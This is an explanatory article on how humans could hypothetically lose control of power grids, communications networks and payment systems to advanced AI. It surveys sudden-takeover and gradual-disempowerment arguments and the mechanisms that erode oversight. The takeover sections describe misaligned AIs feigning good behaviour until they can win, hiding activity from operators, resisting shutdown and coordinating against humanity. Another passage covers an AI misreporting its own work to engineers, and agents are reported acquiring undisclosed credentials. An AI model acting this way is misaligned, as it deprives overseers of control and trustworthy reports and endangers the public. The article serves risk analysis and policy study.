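# Loss of human control over power grids, communications and finance to a superintelligent AI

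## What it means to lose control of power, communications and finance

Loss of human control over critical infrastructure is a hypothetical outcome in which a superintelligent AI takes control of power grids, communications networks and financial systems, and the governments and companies responsible for them can no longer direct or stop the AI. Critical infrastructure means the systems whose failure would quickly endanger life, the economy or government. A superintelligence is a hypothetical AI far better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive work. Lawmakers and security services are already concerned about the broader risk that some form of AI might escape control. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix et al., 2025) cites California's Senate Bill 53 and the code of practice under the EU's AI Act, both of which oblige developers to assess and mitigate this risk. The head of MI5, Britain's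 domestic security service, has warned of "potential future risks" from autonomous AI that may evade human oversight, according to a House of Lords Library briefing.

A superintelligent AI would have to take over a mixture of machines, rules and people that differs a good deal between sectors.

### How a power grid stays in balance

Generators must always supply as much power as customers use. The large conventional ones all turn in step, and their common speed is called the frequency. In North America it stays near 60 cycles a second (60 hertz), falling when demand exceeds supply and rising when supply exceeds demand. NERC's *Balancing and Frequency Control* (2021), a guide from the body that writes the continent's reliability standards, groups the controls that keep it there by how quickly they act. If a big power station fails, the spinning mass of the other generators gives up energy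 for the first few seconds, which slows the fall in frequency. Governors, which work on a generator much as cruise control works on a car, then raise output and stop the fall within about a minute, with no outside instruction. Over the next ten minutes or so, control-room software called automatic generation control brings the frequency back to 60 hertz. It collects readings every two to six seconds, calculates how far its area is out of balance and sends generators new settings. In NERC's example, an area has bought 300 megawatts from its neighbours but is drawing 310, so it is 10 short. Frequency is also slightly high, at 60.01 hertz, and the area's share of bringing it down is a 5-megawatt cut in generation. Subtracting that from the shortfall means the area should generate 5 megawatts more.

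People make the slower decisions. Operators choose a day ahead which plants will run in each hour, starting with the cheapest, and then adjust the plan as demand departs from the forecast. This is called dispatch, and the US Department of Energy's *How it Works* describes more than 60 organisations that do it across the country. PJM's *What Happens in the Control Room* (2026) describes one of them, which serves more than 67 million people. PJM's operators tell power companies to raise or lower output, watch the transmission lines for overloads, and keep a second control room running in parallel at all times. Their decisions take effect through operational technology (OT), the computers and controllers that run physical equipment. The definition of OT used by NIST, the US standards agency, covers any programmable system that detects or causes a direct change in the physical world.

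Some of this equipment acts too fast for anyone to supervise. A protective relay detects a faulty line or machine and trips a circuit breaker to isolate it. The quickest schemes do this within a single cycle, a sixtieth of a second, according to IEEE's *Protective relaying*. Other relays cut off blocks of customers if the frequency sinks too low. Otherwise, generators would disconnect to protect themselves, which would lower the frequency further and drive off more generators until the whole grid collapsed. In Texas in February 2021, when cold weather knocked out power plants and this spiral began, the grid operator had utilities black out customers in rotation over three days to stop it.

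### How communications networks carry traffic

Nobody runs the internet as a whole. It consists of about 74,000 independently operated networks, according to the White House's *Roadmap to Enhancing Internet Routing Security* (2024). These networks connect through routers, the devices that pass each packet of data towards its destination. The routers use a common set of rules, the Border Gateway Protocol, to exchange information about which addresses lie where. Domain name servers turn a web address into a number that routers can use. Within a telephone or internet company, traffic from homes and mobile masts usually flows into a core network of large routers. Engineers supervise the company's network from an operations centre and connect to the equipment through a management network.

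A network failure can also lock out the engineers who need to fix it. In July 2022 the Canadian carrier Rogers lost its core network for 26 hours, and more than 12 million customers lost service. Xona Partners' *Assessment of Rogers Networks for Resiliency and Reliability* (2024), written for Canada's telecoms regulator, traces the outage to a routine upgrade. Staff deleted a filter from one set of routers, routing data flooded the core, and the core routers crashed within minutes. Rogers' management network ran on the same core, so its engineers could not get into their equipment remotely. Many could not phone each other either, because they used Rogers phones. The company sent people to the sites, along with SIM cards from its competitors, and needed about 14 hours to find the cause.

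### How payments and markets clear

A payment starts as a message, and the money moves afterwards. When a customer in Spain pays by card, the shop's terminal usually sends a request through a processing company to the bank that issued the card, which checks the customer's identity and balance, looks for signs of fraud and approves the sale. Clearing works out what the banks owe one another, and settlement is the payment of those debts. Spanish card payments settle the next day (Cremades, Esandi and Pérez, 2025, *The Impact of the 28 April 2025 Blackout on Spain’s Payment Systems*). Large transfers between banks in the euro area instead go through T2, which settles them in real time in central bank money. Trades in financial markets need two further institutions. A central counterparty stands between buyer and seller, so that each deals with it instead of the other. A central securities depository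 makes sure that securities and payment change hands after the trade. The Bank of England (2026) puts daily payments through the British systems it supervises at over £400 billion and daily securities settlement at over £1 trillion, while central counterparties clear contracts with a face value of trillions of pounds.

### How the three depend on one another

On 28 April 2025 a blackout covered mainland Spain and Portugal. ENTSO-E (2026), the association of European grid operators, attributes it to many interacting factors, including oscillations, gaps in voltage control and generators that disconnected in quick succession. The final collapse took about 90 seconds, according to heise's *Blackout on the Iberian Peninsula*, and automatic protection cut the peninsula off from the rest of Europe, which kept its power.

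Communications failed next, but more slowly, because many mobile masts have batteries or generators. Kehoe (2025), in *From Vulnerability to Resilience*, found from signal data that the share of mobile users in Portugal with no service at all rose from under 0.1 percent to over 10 percent within two hours, and to more than a third by the evening as backup power ran out. The loss of both power and communications disrupted payments. In Spain, card payments fell by about 55 percent against a comparable day, and fewer than 4 percent of cash machines had an alternative source of power. In many places, connections did not return until two hours after the electricity did. Cremades and colleagues also found that large-value settlement carried on without incident. The settlement system's computers are in Italy and Germany, and the Spanish institutions that use it had their own contingency systems.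 How far a failure spreads therefore depends a good deal on backup systems and distance from the failure.

The power grid also depends on communications and finance. Automatic generation control cannot work without a steady supply of readings from the field, which communications networks carry. In the regions that serve about two-thirds of US electricity demand, operators settle dispatch through markets in which generators bid. But the grid depends on these systems less than they depend on it, at least in the short run. Generator governors respond to the frequency they measure locally, without a network connection, so losing communications would degrade control of the grid before it stopped the current.

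AI depends on power, communications and finance. Data centres need electricity and water to run and telecommunications to be of any use, and private investors fund them with hundreds of billions of dollars. Operators are also bringing AI into the infrastructure itself, so "the dependencies run both ways" (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, *Load-Bearing*, 2026). An AI system that brought down the grid would lose its own power once the backup generators ran out of fuel.

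### What "loss of control" means

An AI agent is an AI system that takes many steps towards a goal with little or no human input between steps. As of December 2026, agents often complete software work that would take a skilled person a day or more. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) reports that some agents have acquired and used credentials and accounts their operators didn't know about. No AI system has taken control of any country's infrastructure.

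Misalignment is a gap between what an AI system pursues and what the people responsible for it want. An agent told to keep electricity cheap might do so by keeping dangerously little generating capacity in reserve. That would be misalignment, but if the operators noticed and changed its instructions, they would still be in control.

The most widely used definition of loss of control comes from *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), published by RAND, an American research institute. It covers situations in which "human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI", with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences. "General-purpose" excludes relays and governors, which nobody oversees from second to second but which can each do only one thing. "Adequately" is vague because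 it leaves open how much oversight is enough.

Other definitions set different thresholds. Tsinghua CISS, a security studies centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, counts a system as out of control if people cannot effectively oversee it *or* if it fails to operate in line with human-intended objectives. The second condition would cover a great deal of ordinary bad software. *Q&A* (2026), from the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a US think tank, requires the model to have departed from its authorised limits so far that a human operator can no longer prevent or constrain the result. Anyone using the Tsinghua definition will therefore count many more incidents than anyone using IST's. Apollo Research, the AI safety organisation that published the playbook by Stix and colleagues, complains that policymakers are having to act without any shared understanding of the term.

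Still, RAND's definition is clear enough to distinguish loss of control from misuse, in which a person directs an AI to do harm, and from ordinary breakdowns, such as the Rogers outage. Colgan and colleagues observe that both "have owners who can be ordered to act". Police can arrest a hacker, and the engineers at Rogers wanted to restore their network. Misuse can still become loss of control if an AI agent keeps operating after the criminal who launched it is arrested and nobody else can stop it.

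### Disrupting, operating, owning and refusing

Talk of an AI "taking over" the grid or the banks tends to run together four different things.

Disrupting infrastructure means stopping it from working. One deleted filter took down Rogers's network, and a capable attacker, whether human or AI, might cause such a failure on purpose. The damage can be terrible, but a saboteur who blacks out a city has not gained the power to run its grid, and people can start repairs as soon as they find the fault.

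Software already runs infrastructure from moment to moment. For example, automatic generation control raises and lowers the output of power stations all day. Handing more of this work to AI might make a grid harder to understand or to run by hand, a serious problem discussed later. But an AI that dispatches generators under instructions people can change is still under human control.

Owning a system is also different from controlling it. The independent organisations that run much of the US grid own no power stations or transmission lines, and the Department of Energy notes that they have no power of enforcement over the companies that do. Owners are still subject to the state. The Bank of England recently fined Vocalink, a company in the British payments industry, £11.9 million for failing to comply fully with one of the Bank's directions. A company that owned a payment system would be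 just as subject to such orders if an AI came to direct it.

An AI system would be out of control if the people responsible told it to stop or change course, it carried on, and they had no workable way to make it comply. Vocalink also fell short of an order, but the Bank could punish it, and a firm that needs its money, staff and legal standing has reason to obey next time. Control can be lost even if some means of regaining it remain. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, separates cases in which regaining control is impossible from those in which it is merely "extremely costly". The second kind is easy to imagine with infrastructure. A government might be able to cut the power to an AI that ran its payment system, but still hesitate for as long as nobody could buy food without it.

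## Sudden takeover and gradual disempowerment as arguments

Writers who fear that people could lose control of society's essential systems to AI make three main arguments. Some expect a sudden takeover, in which an AI system deliberately seizes power over a short period. Others expect gradual disempowerment, in which AI replaces people in the systems society depends on and people slowly lose influence without any seizure of power. In a mixed version, people hand over control of those systems step by step, and misaligned AI later refuses to give it back. Gradual disempowerment and the mixed version both draw on an idea much older than modern AI, that people might be free to switch off a machine but never dare to because they could not live without it.

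### Machines too useful to switch off

In Forster's short story *The Machine Stops* (1909), people live underground in separate cells, and a worldwide Machine supplies their air, light, food and conversation. Nobody has conquered them. Since hardly anyone wants to visit the surface, they abolish the respirators, their only means of surviving there. Each technician knows one part of the work, and there is "not one who understood the monster as a whole". The New Statesman has applied that passage to self-driving cars whose engineers cannot find out why a car made a particular decision. When the music develops a fault and the bath water starts to stink, Forster's people complain for a while and then get used to it. Then the repair apparatus breaks down too. The inhabitants of Sumatra are asked to familiarise themselves with the central power station, which is in France. Communications fail worldwide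 without warning, and the light and air fail soon afterwards.

In E. M. Forster's "The Machine Stops", the Machine wears out and nobody knows how to mend it. It never refuses an order to stop, so the story is mostly about the loss of manual fallback, meaning the staff, skills and equipment needed to run a service without its automated controls. But Kuno, who rebels against the Machine, suspects that "if it could work without us, it would let us die."

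Other early writers worried more about the goals machines might pursue. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) traces this concern from the novelist Samuel Butler, who wrote in 1863 of machines dominating humanity, through the mathematician Alan Turing in 1950, to Norbert Wiener, a founder of cybernetics, who warned in 1960 against trusting machines whose purposes differ from ours.

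The clearest short statement of the argument from dependence is by Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs killed three people. Joy (2000), in *Why the future doesn't need us*, reprinted it from a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil. Joy, who was chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, learned who had written the passage only when he turned the page. Kaczynski had gravely injured a friend of his, and Joy thought Kaczynski's actions criminally insane, but he still saw "some merit in the reasoning".

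Kaczynski supposes that machines can do everything better than people. People then let the machines make more and more decisions because the results are better. In time, the decisions that keep society running become too complicated for people to make intelligently. By then, turning off the machines "would amount to suicide", so people have to accept whatever the machines decide. Kaczynski says this could happen without people deliberately handing over power or machines seizing it.

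The argument's weak point is its last step, which assumes that nobody has kept an alternative going. A country that still paid for trained crews and hand-operated controls might suffer badly when it switched off its machines, but it would survive. Kaczynski also allows that people might keep control of the machines, though he expects that only a "tiny elite" would hold it. That could be terrible for everyone else, but it would not be loss of control to an AI. Joy raised a related worry with the computer designer Danny Hillis when he asked about Kurzweil's forecast that people would merge with robots. Hillis answered that the changes would come gradually and people would get used to them. But people can also get used to changes that harm them, as Forster's characters did when their bath water turned foul.

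### Seizing power by surprise

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the argument for sudden takeover its best-known form in *Superintelligence* (2014). His argument depends on two theses about goals, which Kasirzadeh sets out. According to the orthogonality thesis, a highly intelligent AI could have almost any final goal, good or bad. According to the instrumental convergence thesis, many different goals would lead an AI to take the same intermediate steps, such as staying switched on and acquiring resources. In Bostrom's famous example, a superintelligence told to make as many paperclips as possible might, without malice, kill people to stop them from switching it off or to turn their bodies into paperclips.

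A dangerous goal matters only if the AI can act on it. Bostrom imagines an AI with "cognitive superpowers", which Holden Karnofsky summarises in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, an essay on the blog Cold Takes. The AI could improve its own design, break into software across the world, manipulate people, make a lot of money and invent weapons that overpower armies. It would also plan well enough to avoid attempting anything that people might detect and stop. If this gave it a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that nobody could stop it from doing what it wanted, people would get no second chance.

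Karnofsky thinks the danger remains even if AI never gets much cleverer than people, because so many copies could run at once. Training an AI takes far more computing power than running it. Suppose a company trains the first AI that can do any job a person could do remotely from a computer. Using figures from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, Karnofsky estimates that the computing power used for training could then run several hundred million copies for about a year each. That is over a hundred times the personnel of the US armed forces, including reserves, and 5 to 10 percent of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money, rent more computers and soon number in the billions.

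Karnofsky accepts that unplugging servers would make things harder for the AIs, but expects a large population of them to find some way around it, for instance by winning human allies or hiding their activity from the company that ran them. Meanwhile, people would do most of the spreading of AI through the economy, because it is profitable. Misaligned AIs would mostly behave well and wait until they saw a real chance of winning, as people who want a revolution often do. There might well be warning signs, but civil wars can break out despite warning signs too.

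This argument depends on AIs coordinating. Karnofsky assumes, for the sake of argument, that AIs "coordinate with each other to try and overthrow humanity", and leaves the reasons for another essay. One objection is that AIs in the hands of many companies and governments would balance one another. He answers that if the AIs are willing to work together, only their total strength against humans matters. This is true, but the objection is a reason to doubt that they would work together. A hundred million copies that want different things, or that mostly do what their owners ask, would not act as one force against humans.

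Karnofsky says little about power grids or banks. In his account, AIs might infiltrate computers so thoroughly that they could disable or control most people's equipment, but they would do so to win a conflict.

### Losing influence without a seizure

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, do without power-seeking AI altogether. They make six claims:

1. Economies, governments and other large systems broadly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees that they will continue to.
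2. People keep these systems on course in two ways. They act on them explicitly, for example by voting and by choosing what to buy. They also influence them implicitly, because the systems need human labour and thought to work at all.
3. If the systems come to need people less, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where a system already rewards things that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
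5. The systems affect one another, so failure in one can make another worse. A company can use its wealth to change the law, and the new law can make it wealthier.
6. If enough of them go wrong together, people end up unable to command resources or influence what happens, and perhaps unable to keep themselves alive.

The more original part of the argument concerns implicit control, the influence people have because institutions need their work and cooperation. A government that depends on taxes has a reason to keep its people educated and productive. An army of human soldiers may refuse to fire on a crowd. Even a dictator needs people to staff the security services. Nobody designed these dependencies as safeguards, and Kulveit and colleagues think we overlook them because we have never seen a society without them. Wages still make up about 60 percent of US output, a share that has hardly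 moved in over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 percent. If AI did most of the work, people could still vote, strike and boycott, but strikes and boycotts would achieve little if machines could do the strikers' jobs and the boycotters had no money.

Competition would push firms and states to hand more decisions to AI, even if they disliked the result. A firm that insisted on checking every AI decision would lose business to one that didn't. Firms can copy AI for the price of computing power, whereas training a person takes years. Once people expect AI to take over some kind of work, they stop learning to do it, which makes the handover even more likely. A state might redistribute the profits, but its citizens would then depend on the state for their income while the state no longer depended on their taxes. Kulveit and colleagues call this "shifting the burden".

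"Gradual Disempowerment" distinguishes two degrees of disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people may live very well, perhaps on dividends or a basic income, while their share of economic decisions shrinks towards zero. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs in a world that looks rich by economic measures, perhaps because AI-run businesses outbid them for land, energy and raw materials.

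The best historical evidence Kulveit and colleagues offer is the rentier state, a country whose government lives on oil or similar income instead of taxing its citizens. Such governments can more easily ignore their people, which supports the claim that people have influence when governments depend on them. But people still staff the ministries and armies of every oil state, so no case yet shows what happens when they don't. Critics also doubt that owners and voters would stand by while people were replaced, an objection discussed later.

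It is also hard to say when gradual disempowerment has occurred. Kulveit and colleagues list the location of the thresholds beyond which human influence is lost as an open research question, and *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) calls for a formal framework to define the process even within the military. Gradual disempowerment also does not fit easily with RAND's definition of loss of control, under which human oversight fails to constrain an AI, because every AI in Kulveit and colleagues' story might do just what its owner told it to. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) deals with this by treating humanity as a special case. Humanity has no central authority for an AI to disobey, so it can lose control through many local delegations that are often sensible individually.

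Kulveit and colleagues analyse the economy, culture and states, and touch on power grids, communications networks and payment systems only briefly. For example, they suggest that financial markets might come to move too quickly for people to take part, and that an economy might become so devoted to the needs of AI that it "fails to maintain infrastructure and supply chains" that people need to survive. They do not explain how either would happen.

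Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis relates more closely to infrastructure. In this scenario, many smaller disruptions caused by AI weaken the systems a society relies on, until a modest shock sets off failures that spread from one system to the next and the society collapses permanently. In relative disempowerment, by contrast, everything may keep working well, but for someone else's purposes.

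### Handing over control and not getting it back

*What failure looks like* (2019), by the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano, combines slow delegation to AI with a breakdown at the end. Christiano observes that machine learning is best at goals that people can measure quickly. A police force, for example, can reduce reported crime by discouraging complaints, which is easier than preventing crime. AI that learns by trial and error will find many such shortcuts. For some time people notice, choose better measures and ban the worst abuses. Eventually the system becomes too complicated for them to correct without more AI, which has measurable targets of its own. There may never be a moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong. Christiano calls this "going out with a whimper".

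At this point in the argument, no AI system has refused an order. Christiano then adds a premise about training. Developers try out a huge number of ways for an AI to behave and keep the ones that score well. An AI that wanted influence would have a good reason to score well, because people give more responsibility to systems that perform. Testing would then have trouble telling it apart from an AI that simply did its job. Christiano says he doesn't know how often training would produce influence-seeking systems, though he finds it very plausible that it would do so by default. The rest of the argument depends on whether it would, which is a question more for experiments on AI systems than for argument.

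At first, influence-seeking systems would make themselves useful. Their incentives would change once society could no longer recover from a correlated failure, in which many systems fail at once because they share a component, a supplier or a model. The systems would then gain more from holding power after a collapse than from cooperating to prevent one. Christiano expects the failure to begin during an existing crisis, perhaps a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. A few automated systems would misbehave, pushing others into conditions their training never covered, and the failures would multiply. He calls this "going out with a bang". There might be little warning, since people who dealt promptly with every small failure might never see a medium-sized one.

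Humans could also lose control quietly. Once AI runs most of the police, the bureaucracy and the armed forces, a leader might give an order and find that nothing happens. Any attempt to correct this would have to go through the same automated institutions.

In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Christiano gave two reasons why people could not undo delegation on this scale. They would have no alternative to the AI systems doing the work, and the systems could stop them from trying. If people only lacked an alternative, they could spend ten years building one with the help of obedient AI. They would lose that option only if the AI were both misaligned and strong enough to resist. One commenter under the 2019 post complained that readers tend to miss the second reason and imagine a takeover without robot armies. The commenter said that every serious army would be robotic by then.

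Christiano adds that if AI improved fast enough, he would expect something more like the stereotypical sudden takeover, because there would be less time to deploy AI throughout the economy first. A very rapid rise to superintelligence therefore weakens the argument from dependence, since people would have little time to come to rely on AI for services such as electricity.

### What a claim about grids and networks needs

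None of these arguments, as it stands, shows that people could lose control of a power grid. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) make the general point that evidence for one step towards a catastrophe does not automatically support the others. They also point out that delegation alone does not disempower people who still have the right to decide, an alternative to use, and institutions that can change the arrangement.

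The sudden takeover argument holds only if the AI could keep power stations running against the wishes of their staff, or manage without the public grid, because a long blackout would cut power to the AI's own data centres.

Markets that move too fast for people to take part in them don't by themselves establish gradual disempowerment, because people may still be able to close a market they cannot follow. Neglect isn't sufficient either. Suppose data centres bought nearly all the electricity in a region, and the local utility stopped maintaining the lines to the villages because they were unprofitable. A regulator could order the utility to repair them, so the argument works only if the regulator has lost the power to insist or no longer wants to.

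The mixed version is the closest to a real claim about infrastructure, so it needs the most added assumptions. AI must have the authority to control breakers, routers and settlement accounts, where today it might only advise the person who does. The manual fallback must have decayed so far that switching off the AI would do more harm than people could bear. Failures must also be correlated, because otherwise neighbours could help. When Spain and Portugal lost power in 2025, for example, the rest of Europe kept its supply. Some of the AI in charge must also be misaligned, because relying on an obedient AI is not loss of control.

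### Would powerful AI leave people powerless?

*AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (Bales, 2024) asks whether people must lose power if AI becomes very powerful. Bales, a philosopher, thinks other writers have neglected this step in the argument. He distinguishes power-to, the capacity to do things, from power-over, the ability to get others to do what they otherwise wouldn't. If someone gains illegitimate power over you, you lose by definition. But when a researcher cures cancer and gets rich, both the researcher and the patients gain power-to. The usual reason for expecting AI to seek power is that power helps with almost any goal. That reason concerns power-to, so it does not directly follow that people would lose anything.

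The gap between having a capability and having power over people is narrower for infrastructure. An AI that built its own power stations in a desert might leave everyone else's supply alone, but whoever runs the only transmission line into a city can cut the city off. Human grid operators have this power today, and we accept it because they can be sued, sacked or imprisoned. Bales gives the example of an honourable basketball coach, who has considerable power over the players but does not disempower them, because they consent to it and it serves their interests.

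Bales also distinguishes three kinds of human disempowerment. Domination is subjection to illegitimate power. Incapacitation is losing the ability to build a decent life, as people would if electricity and payment systems stayed down. Disenfranchisement is humanity's loss of influence over the direction of civilisation. It resembles Kulveit and colleagues' relative disempowerment in that people could still live comfortably.

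Bales lists ten claims behind the argument that powerful AI would lead to severe versions of these, though not all ten have to be true. Four are about goals: some AI systems will pursue goals, some of these goals will be very broad in scale and time, people won't be able to make them compatible with human flourishing, and the goals will reward seeking power. Three are about ability: such systems will be much more capable than people at relevant tasks, they will outnumber us, and we will voluntarily hand them a lot of power. The other three are about the situation in which AI would act, and two of them are particularly relevant to infrastructure.

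One claim is that AI must fall into what Bales calls a "Goldilocks zone", where it is strong enough to overpower people but still has something to gain from their labour or to fear from their resistance. An AI that could run a grid but needed human crews to repair the lines would be in that zone. An AI with its own robots might have no use for the crews and nothing to fear from them, and so no reason to control them, though it could still harm people by taking resources they need. The other claim is that force would serve AI better than trade, so that an AI needing line crews would do better to threaten to black out their homes than to pay them. Bales doubts that this is inevitable, since force invites retaliation and people would have AI systems of their own to help them.

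Bales concludes that the case for human disempowerment is fairly strong if the assumptions of Bostrom and like-minded writers hold, but that the existing arguments for those assumptions are speculative. He guesses that AI won't seek power insatiably. He leaves aside what might happen if a great many AI systems with modest goals each took a little, though he notes that locusts can strip a landscape that way. Much of Kulveit and colleagues' argument is about this kind of cumulative effect, so Bales's doubts about insatiably power-seeking AI weaken the case for gradual disempowerment much less than the case for sudden takeover.

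The versions of the argument also differ in how many AI systems they involve and how quickly humans lose control. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), for example, classifies gradual loss of control as unintentional, caused by many agents, and lacking a single defining event.

| Version | Intent | Speed | Number of AI systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden takeover by a superintelligence (Bostrom) | The AI seeks power because power serves its goal | Abrupt, after preparation that people fail to detect | One is enough, if nobody can stop it |
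| Sudden takeover by human-level AI (Karnofsky) | The AIs want to defeat humanity, which Karnofsky assumes for the sake of argument | AI spreads through the economy first, then strikes quickly | Hundreds of millions or more, working together |
| Gradual disempowerment (Kulveit and colleagues) | None needed; firms, states and individuals follow their own incentives | Incremental, perhaps with no identifiable turning point | Many, with no need to coordinate |
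| Mixed version (Christiano) | Some systems seek influence but behave well while it pays | Slow delegation, then a rapid breakdown or a quiet refusal | Many, which fail together |

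## How human institutions would lose their leverage

In all the arguments for a loss of control, people end up unable to make an AI change course. An institution has leverage over a system if it can credibly withhold something the system needs, or switch the system off with consequences people can tolerate. Having a switch is therefore not enough. Sienicki and Sienicki observe that people with the power to stop a system can still be under strong pressure to keep it running.

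Seven mechanisms could bring institutions to this point. Most of them require no hostile AI, and all of them can fail.

### Competitive pressure to delegate

In an electricity market where prices change every few minutes, one company might let an AI agent bid without a trader's approval. The agent would catch price changes that slower rivals miss, so the company would earn more. The rivals would still be paying traders to approve each bid, and the traders would rarely find anything to correct. Even if this check prevented one disaster in ten years, it would look like a waste of money in the other nine, so the rivals would drop it and let the traders go. After that, no company could bring back human approval on its own without losing money, even if all of them would prefer a market in which everyone checked.

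Kulveit and colleagues add that regulation favours AI over human workers. A company that employs people pays social security contributions and has to follow rules on wages and safety, while one that uses AI has few equivalent obligations. States are under pressure to use AI too, because a country that keeps people in charge of its defence or economic planning may fall behind one that doesn't.

The pressure is weaker where there is no competition. The grid operator PJM has no rival trying to balance the same grid, so it can keep people in its control room without losing customers, though a regulator that tightened its budget might have the same effect as a competitor. Competing companies can keep their checks if the law requires all of them to do so. But a trading firm can move to a country with looser rules much more easily than a power station can, so finance is more exposed than electricity.

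### Decisions too fast for human review

SWIFT is the network banks use to send each other payment instructions. In 2016 it carried more than 6.5 billion messages, according to *Weaponised interdependence*, Farrell and Newman's (2019) study of how states exploit global networks. That is nearly 18 million a day. Reviewing each message for one minute would take about 37,000 people working eight hours a day, with no days off.

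When there are too many decisions to approve one by one, people review a sample. Later, they may let an AI choose the sample because it is better at spotting unusual decisions. Eventually, a person with a formal right of veto learns about a decision only after it has taken effect. Kulveit and colleagues expect close oversight of AI labour to fail for this reason.

Speed alone doesn't remove human control. Protective relays act too fast for anyone to supervise, but engineers decide in advance what will trip them. Time to correct mistakes also helps. Banks have some hours to notice an error in card payments that settle the next day, before they pay one another, but no such time with transfers that settle in real time. People lose control of fast decisions if the decisions are hard to undo and nobody has set limits that the AI cannot change.

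### Loss of manual fallback

Running a power grid by hand roughly means that operators phone power stations to tell them how much to produce, and crews drive out to work the switches. If an AI takes over these jobs, operators get less practice, and the grid company may not replace the experienced ones when they retire. It may also swap switches that crews can work by hand for cheaper ones that respond only to remote commands. Each saving makes sense as long as the AI works, but together they mean that people can run less of the grid without it and need longer to restore the rest.

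*The enrichment paradox* (2026), a mathematical model of human dependence on AI, suggests that a loss of human skill may be very hard to reverse. In the model, people learn more slowly the less skill they have left, and those with almost none learn almost nothing. Recovery in the model is orders of magnitude slower than the original loss. The model also has a threshold beyond which a small improvement in AI can cause human skill to collapse suddenly.

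These results come from the model's equations, not from measurements of real skill loss, which are discussed later. The results may be too pessimistic for a power grid, because engineers who had forgotten how to run one could relearn from simulators, or from colleagues abroad if some country had kept the skill.

Regular practice would prevent much of the loss of skill. *The enrichment paradox* recommends "fire drills" in which people do the work without AI, and in its model a small increase in practice preserves a disproportionately large amount of skill. But the law doesn't yet require such practice. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) surveyed forty laws and other instruments for governing AI in the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam. None of them requires an operator to be able to deliver its service without AI.

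### Reliance on the AI's own reports

Before anyone can decide to stop a system, someone has to notice that it is going wrong. Engineers at a telephone company monitor their network through software that collects readings from thousands of devices. An AI that summarises the readings saves them time, and they gradually stop looking at the originals. If the company then lets the same AI configure the routers, the AI is reporting on its own work. A mistake in its picture of the network would lead to both wrong settings and a report that shows no problem. A misaligned AI might also leave out anything that would make the engineers intervene.

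When Rogers' network failed in 2022, its engineers couldn't monitor it because their monitoring depended on the same network, but they at least knew that they couldn't see it.

How much an AI could conceal depends on the sector. Anyone with a cheap meter can measure the grid's frequency at a wall socket, and residents notice a blackout. An AI could more easily misreport how much generating capacity is in reserve, or how a router will behave in a situation that hasn't arisen yet. Money is probably the hardest to check. As the finance blog Moneyness explains, a payment consists of two banks updating their databases in step. Someone who doubts a balance can only compare it with other records.

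Separate instruments, and ledgers that the AI cannot alter, would defeat this mechanism if somebody reads them. Perez argues for a legal equivalent that would let supervisors and independent evaluators demand the evidence they need to justify a stop.

### States that no longer need citizens' labour and taxes

The mechanisms described so far weaken operators' control over machines. Citizens could also lose their influence over the state, which is supposed to give the operators their orders. Kulveit and colleagues argue that governments that depend on their citizens serve them better, and cite South Korea and Taiwan. Authoritarian governments there invested in education and the rule of law, which helped turn both countries into democracies within two generations. If AI companies produced most of a country's output and paid most of its taxes, its government would have less reason to listen to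 voters and more reason to please the companies.

This would also make AI harder to switch off. If a country's banks ran almost entirely on AI and provided a large share of its tax revenue, an order to shut down the AI would cut off that revenue just when the government needed money for the emergency. There would also be few bank employees left to raise the alarm or refuse to keep working.

Even if a government no longer depended on its citizens' taxes, it would still need people as police, soldiers and officials, as today's oil states do. Citizens would fully lose their leverage only if AI took over those jobs too. Their current control is also easy to exaggerate. If a majority of voters wanted a company to switch off one data centre, they could not make it happen quickly.

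### Coercion through chokepoints

A chokepoint is a part of a network that most traffic, power or money must pass through, so whoever runs it can cut others off. Farrell and Newman explain how businesses create chokepoints without meaning to. A bank gains most by joining the payment network with the most members, so the biggest network keeps growing. A competitor has to persuade many members to move at once. Over time, most traffic passes through a few hubs.

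A state with legal authority over a network hub can collect the information that passes through it, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect. It can also cut its adversaries off from the hub, which they call the chokepoint effect. Their term for exploiting networks in these ways is weaponized interdependence.

European and American banks set up the interbank messaging system SWIFT in 1973, partly because they feared depending on a system that belonged to a New York bank. By 2016 it served about 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries. In 1992 an intergovernmental body that fights money laundering asked SWIFT for access to its records, and SWIFT refused. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Treasury issued subpoenas for the data. SWIFT kept a copy of its records in Virginia, which made it especially hard to refuse again.

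Ten years later, governments used SWIFT as a chokepoint. In 2012 the European Union, under American pressure, banned it from serving listed Iranian banks, and SWIFT disconnected them. Reconnecting them became one of Iran's priorities in its nuclear negotiations. In 2018 the United States threatened to restore the restrictions. The EU resisted this time, but SWIFT removed important Iranian banks anyway.

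After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, 27 Russian banks were also banned from SWIFT (Gorshkov 2026, *Strategic Adaptations of Russian Banks in Managing Cross-Border Payments*). Russia had anticipated this and had been building its own messaging system since 2014. At first it seemed to cope well, because its exports stayed high. Sharaf and Shahen, in *Can countries replace SWIFT?*, examined monthly data up to February 2024 and found that high oil prices explained much of this resilience. Russia's international reserves fell sharply and stayed under pressure. The exclusion from SWIFT doesn't fully explain this, since Western governments sanctioned Russia's central bank at the same time.

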